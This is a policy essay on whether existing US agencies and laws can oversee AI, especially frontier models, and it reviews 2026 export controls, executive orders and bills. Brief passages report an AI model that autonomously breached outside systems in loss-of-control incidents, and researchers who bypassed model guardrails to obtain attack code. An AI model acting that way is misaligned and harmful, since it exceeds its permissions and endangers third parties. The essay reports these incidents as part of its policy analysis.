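Corrigan and colleagues' fourth premise is that it is "more efficient" to teach an aviation expert about AI than to teach an AI expert about aviation, banking, medicine and everything else. Bank supervision offers some support for this. Between 2019 and 2023 the Comptroller's office reviewed AI at seven large banks and, according to GAO, found that some had classified their machine-learning models as low risk, which meant weaker controls and less frequent checks. An examiner who knew how banks grade their models would spot that, but a machine-learning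 researcher might not think to look. When the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023, most lacked comprehensive policies on AI and several had misrepresented their use of it.

However, these were mostly failures of paperwork and honesty, which experienced supervisors can catch without knowing much about neural networks. Judging whether a learned model will recognize a snow-covered runway takes more specialized knowledge, and Corrigan and colleagues themselves write in the CSET report that the FAA does not appear to employ the experts it needs to update its procedures. The few specialists it had hired by mid-2024 would struggle to cover every aircraft and supplier in the country, and delegating the work, as the agency did with the 737 MAX, carries its own risks.

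Even if industry experts are the better people to train in AI, there may be too few specialists to teach them. Each agency needs at least some specialists of its own, and the agencies all recruit from the same small pool. If each of the 41 agencies in the Stanford count needed ten, the government would have to find 410 people whom AI companies would also like to hire. A central team could be much smaller. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy depends partly on well-resourced experts inside the agencies, but they mention this major condition only in an endnote.

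Progress since then has been slow where GAO has measured it. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had completed four of them, and the other 16 had not yet carried out theirs. The three included the Department of Transportation and the government's personnel office, which had listed job-rotation programs that might increase the number of employees with AI skills.

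The situation for testing is a little better. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Corrigan and colleagues expected to manage the work on standards, continued after the order behind it ended. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by 2026 policy proposals were assigning it more work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

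### The case for a new body

Suppose a bank, a credit union and a hospital all buy tools built on the same flawed AI model. The bank's regulator sees some odd loan refusals, the credit union's regulator sees a few more but can't question the supplier, and the hospital's regulator sees a problem with patient records. Each regulator records a minor incident, and no one is responsible for the model itself. GAO describes a related danger in finance, where reliance on a small group of AI suppliers could create single points of failure.

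A body with power over developers could examine the model once and tell every regulator what it found. It could also keep the scarce specialists together and develop common tests. Corrigan and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this. They say that AI systems raise common problems across industries, that standard ways of testing them don't exist, and that the FAA's joint work with NASA on certifying AI has gone slowly and "risks duplicating work done elsewhere". A statute creating the body could also state its powers clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, and the next president could not revoke it. On this view, speed is the only advantage of CSET's approach that clearly remains, and it shrinks the longer the "near term" lasts.

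In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency and certification of new models, Semafor reported. A smaller proposal, a bill described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Senator Hassan's office, would create an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department to ensure that the most advanced models are evaluated before deployment.

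Supporters of a new regulator usually hope it would be independent, but that hope has become hard to sustain. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, would rather have an independent board write standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. The ruling weakens plans like the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which relied on an independent oversight body, but it doesn't favor existing agencies, because the president controls them too.

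The argument for a shared testing body is stronger than the argument for a single AI regulator. Every agency needs testing and few can do it alone, but aviation experts should still decide what counts as safe enough in a cockpit. Corrigan and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since they see the two approaches as compatible and were already counting on NIST. Their argument supports using existing powers first, but not relying on them alone.

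### The same thesis with opposite aims

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a list of requests to Congress, also favors using existing regulators. It says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. The phrase about expertise is close to CSET's fourth premise.

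CSET wants agencies to identify their existing powers and use them to make AI safer. The White House instead puts its recommendation under the heading of enabling innovation, next to a proposal for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. It asks Congress to give national security agencies enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, but makes no such request for the regulators of aviation, banking or medicine. The White House adopts CSET's conclusion but leaves out the skilled staff and the testing and evaluation that CSET considers essential.

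In a third version of the argument, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues want agencies to impose guardrails now because Congress seems unlikely to act, though they still think new AI laws will be necessary. A fourth version came from the Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group opposed to Foster's bill. According to FedScoop, its president argued that Congress should first work out why existing authorities are insufficient, although GAO had already explained this for the NCUA 11 years earlier.

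People who disagree this much can share the thesis because it concerns who holds the power and leaves open how aggressively they should use it. The thesis is consistent with an agency that has ample authority but no wish to regulate. CSET's argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that agencies will use the authority they have, and Corrigan and colleagues never defend it.

That premise matters more if states can't regulate AI themselves. The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed this in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* as protection against the strictest states. CSET's approach is to find gaps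 in federal power and fill them, but those gaps could stay open if Congress overrode the states and federal agencies did little.

The White House was proposing more than the use of existing law, because the override would itself require an act of Congress. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework goes beyond earlier White House strategies by explicitly asking Congress to legislate. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

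## Whether existing powers reach frontier models

Aviation is an easy case for existing powers because someone has to install an AI system in an aircraft before it can endanger passengers, and the FAA controls that step. A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, has no equivalent step. The same model can draft a lease, tutor a student and look for security holes in a bank's software. Corrigan and colleagues accept that general-purpose systems such as chatbots may need new powers because they may not fit under any existing agency. They mention this only in passing, but by 2026 the question had become the main dispute about AI regulation in Washington.

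### Harm before anyone uses the product

A sector regulator first sees an AI system when a bank, hospital or airline starts using it. Some of the worst harms could come earlier. A thief could steal a model's weights during training. A developer's staff could give a new model access to computer systems, and the model could break into systems belonging to someone else.

That second danger has already occurred. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Existing law covers some of these incidents after they happen. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers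 share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs cite a computer-fraud statute and argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defense. A court can order compensation for such a breach, but no sector regulator was responsible for checking the model beforehand.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to regulate. A developer can switch off a model if the weights are only on its own servers, but once it publishes them, anyone can make a copy and no agency can recall the copies. A health regulator could still forbid hospitals to use the model, but that wouldn't stop a criminal from running it at home.

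### A survey that answered "no"

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published its own survey of existing powers, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, in July 2024, the same month as the CSET report. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) started from the powers a government might want over frontier models, then looked for statutes that might supply them. They define "AI Oversight" as a regime that tracks and licenses both the hardware for making frontier models and the creation of the models, and also licenses their dissemination. They conclude that existing law can't supply all of this and that a complete regime would need substantial new legislation. They think a president should almost never create a licensing program of that size without Congress.

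They then rank the powers that could do part of the job. They deliberately included some long shots, and they estimated how likely the government was to use each power, but not how likely it was to win in court. The main entries were these:

| Power | What it could do | Likelihood of use, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report; steer chips and contracts | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
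| Export Administration Regulations | Require licenses for exports of hardware, software and technology | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shut down or seize devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |
| Federal funding conditions | Make safety rules a condition of government contracts | Reasonably likely |
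| Federal Trade Commission powers | Punish deception and study the industry | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |

Further down come foreign-investment reviews, copyright, antitrust and the laws on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The first three powers in the table are national-security and emergency powers that Congress gave to the president or the Commerce Department. They let officials act quickly, which Corrigan and colleagues count as an advantage of existing law. But they rely little on knowledge of a particular industry, which is the other half of CSET's argument.

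### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used this power to survey defense-related industries.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act for a new purpose, requiring companies building the most capable general-purpose models to report on their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department announced in January 2024 that it had begun requiring these reports, but published almost nothing else about them.

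Critics objected that the Act is meant to support production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues find this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product and section 705 does not require an emergency. They are more troubled by the open-ended duty to report, since each earlier survey covered an industry at a single point in time. Nobody had sued by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the reports.

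Congress last renewed the statute in 2019, and only until September 2025, so any later reporting rule under section 705 would depend on another renewal. A map of existing powers should include expiry dates, which CSET's steps don't mention.

### Is a prompt an export?

The Export Administration Regulations were tested in June 2026. Suppose a hacker abroad asks an American model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it. With CSET's mapping method, it is easy to identify the relevant office and statute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It is harder to determine whether the hacker's conversation with the model counts as an export.

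On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safety guardrails and get working attack code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and common to other models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

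Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) describes the controls as temporary and reports that the department had partly reversed them by about June 30, after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations.

Lutnick cited two powers. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

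Commerce can argue that a model's capabilities cross the border even if its weights stay on an American server. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. The law also defines "technology" broadly enough to include intangible information. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

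The first objection is based on the government's own earlier positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, a judge would not have to defer to a new interpretation that reversed these positions.

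The export rules also distinguish between forms of software. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, the version that programmers write, counts as a "deemed export". Giving that person object code, the version that a computer runs, does not, although an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The Harvard essay asks why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of reverse engineering. One difference is that distillation may be the more practical way to copy what matters. But the distillation theory doesn't fit the facts very well, since officials were reportedly worried about the attack code the models might write. Rozenshtein's theory fits that worry better, but Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

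Lutnick's use of section 744.22 is also odd, because the section concerns a short list of countries and he used it to help justify a rule under which a Canadian needed a license. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

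The case against treating ordinary customer access as an export looks stronger. Commerce has a much better claim over people who can access the weights, including some of Anthropic's foreign employees, because seeing the weights probably counts as a release. Yet these employees were among the first Lutnick exempted, along with the trusted partners' staff. He kept the restriction longest for ordinary customers, where his legal position was weakest.

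One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. The company uses Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. If only the regulations fail to cover remote access, this is a regulatory gap, and Commerce can rewrite its definition of a release. If the statute doesn't cover remote access either, it is an authority gap.

Commerce might have had a less strained option in section 744.6, a rule Bullock and colleagues describe. It bars Americans from "supporting" certain weapons programs and foreign military-intelligence work, and defines support to include almost any service. Because the rule regulates what people do, it applies whether or not a model has been exported. But it wouldn't have justified cutting off every foreigner.

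Export law also generally exempts software that a developer has published without restriction, partly to avoid First Amendment challenges. Commerce could therefore act against two models that Anthropic was able to switch off within hours, but would struggle to stop a company from publishing the weights of an equally dangerous model.

### Who checked the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export license applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same process. After reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the risk.

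Kessler's account is plausible for the usual kind of letter. In August 2022, for example, BIS used one to require Nvidia to get licenses to sell certain chips to China and Russia. But for emerging technologies, section 4817 has the president lead an interagency process to identify the technologies that Commerce may then control. Kessler's answer doesn't settle whether skipping review was proper under that provision.

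Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

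### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide, through a classified testing process, which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing.

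Trump cited no particular statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have made the process compulsory without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the voluntary process: big developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. A test of cyber abilities could also miss a model that is dangerous in other ways.

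In practice, developers cooperated. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia in early August about the framework for reviewing models, with no plan to publish the details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

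Critics on the right and the left call this de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, did so on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, warns that a president could use secret approvals to favor friends and punish critics. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to grant that power and require disclosure and court review.

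The government argues that the framework is voluntary and that the June letter was a separate response to a specific danger. The order's disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the letter did not legally contradict the order, although the Center for American Progress suggests it did. But Kessler weakened the government's defense when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

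The charge is mostly right about the effect, though its best evidence comes from two companies' launches in a single month. A licensing law would normally give a developer a published standard and a way to appeal. In the summer of 2026, a developer that refused to cooperate risked receiving a letter of doubtful legality. It would then have had to delay its launch or go to court, and few companies would choose court.

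On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises at the White House. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. These promises could help address the risks from companies' internal use of their models, which sector regulators miss, but no one announced a way to enforce them. Trump called them "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. By December, the White House had given developers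 until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

As a customer, the government also has power over Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which led some observers to suspect that Commerce had singled it out in June. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, however, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models on national-security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The two cases involve parallel designations under different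 laws, so the second ruling does not simply cancel the first. Neither ruling decides whether a model is safe to release or whether using it from abroad is an export.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this but had not by early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models had stalled by late September. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. Duball wrote at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

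Since then the proposals have become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration on December 4. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, while the MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe that requirement as formalizing what the administration already does.

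All three would put the new regulator in an existing department but give it powers that no agency clearly has now. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
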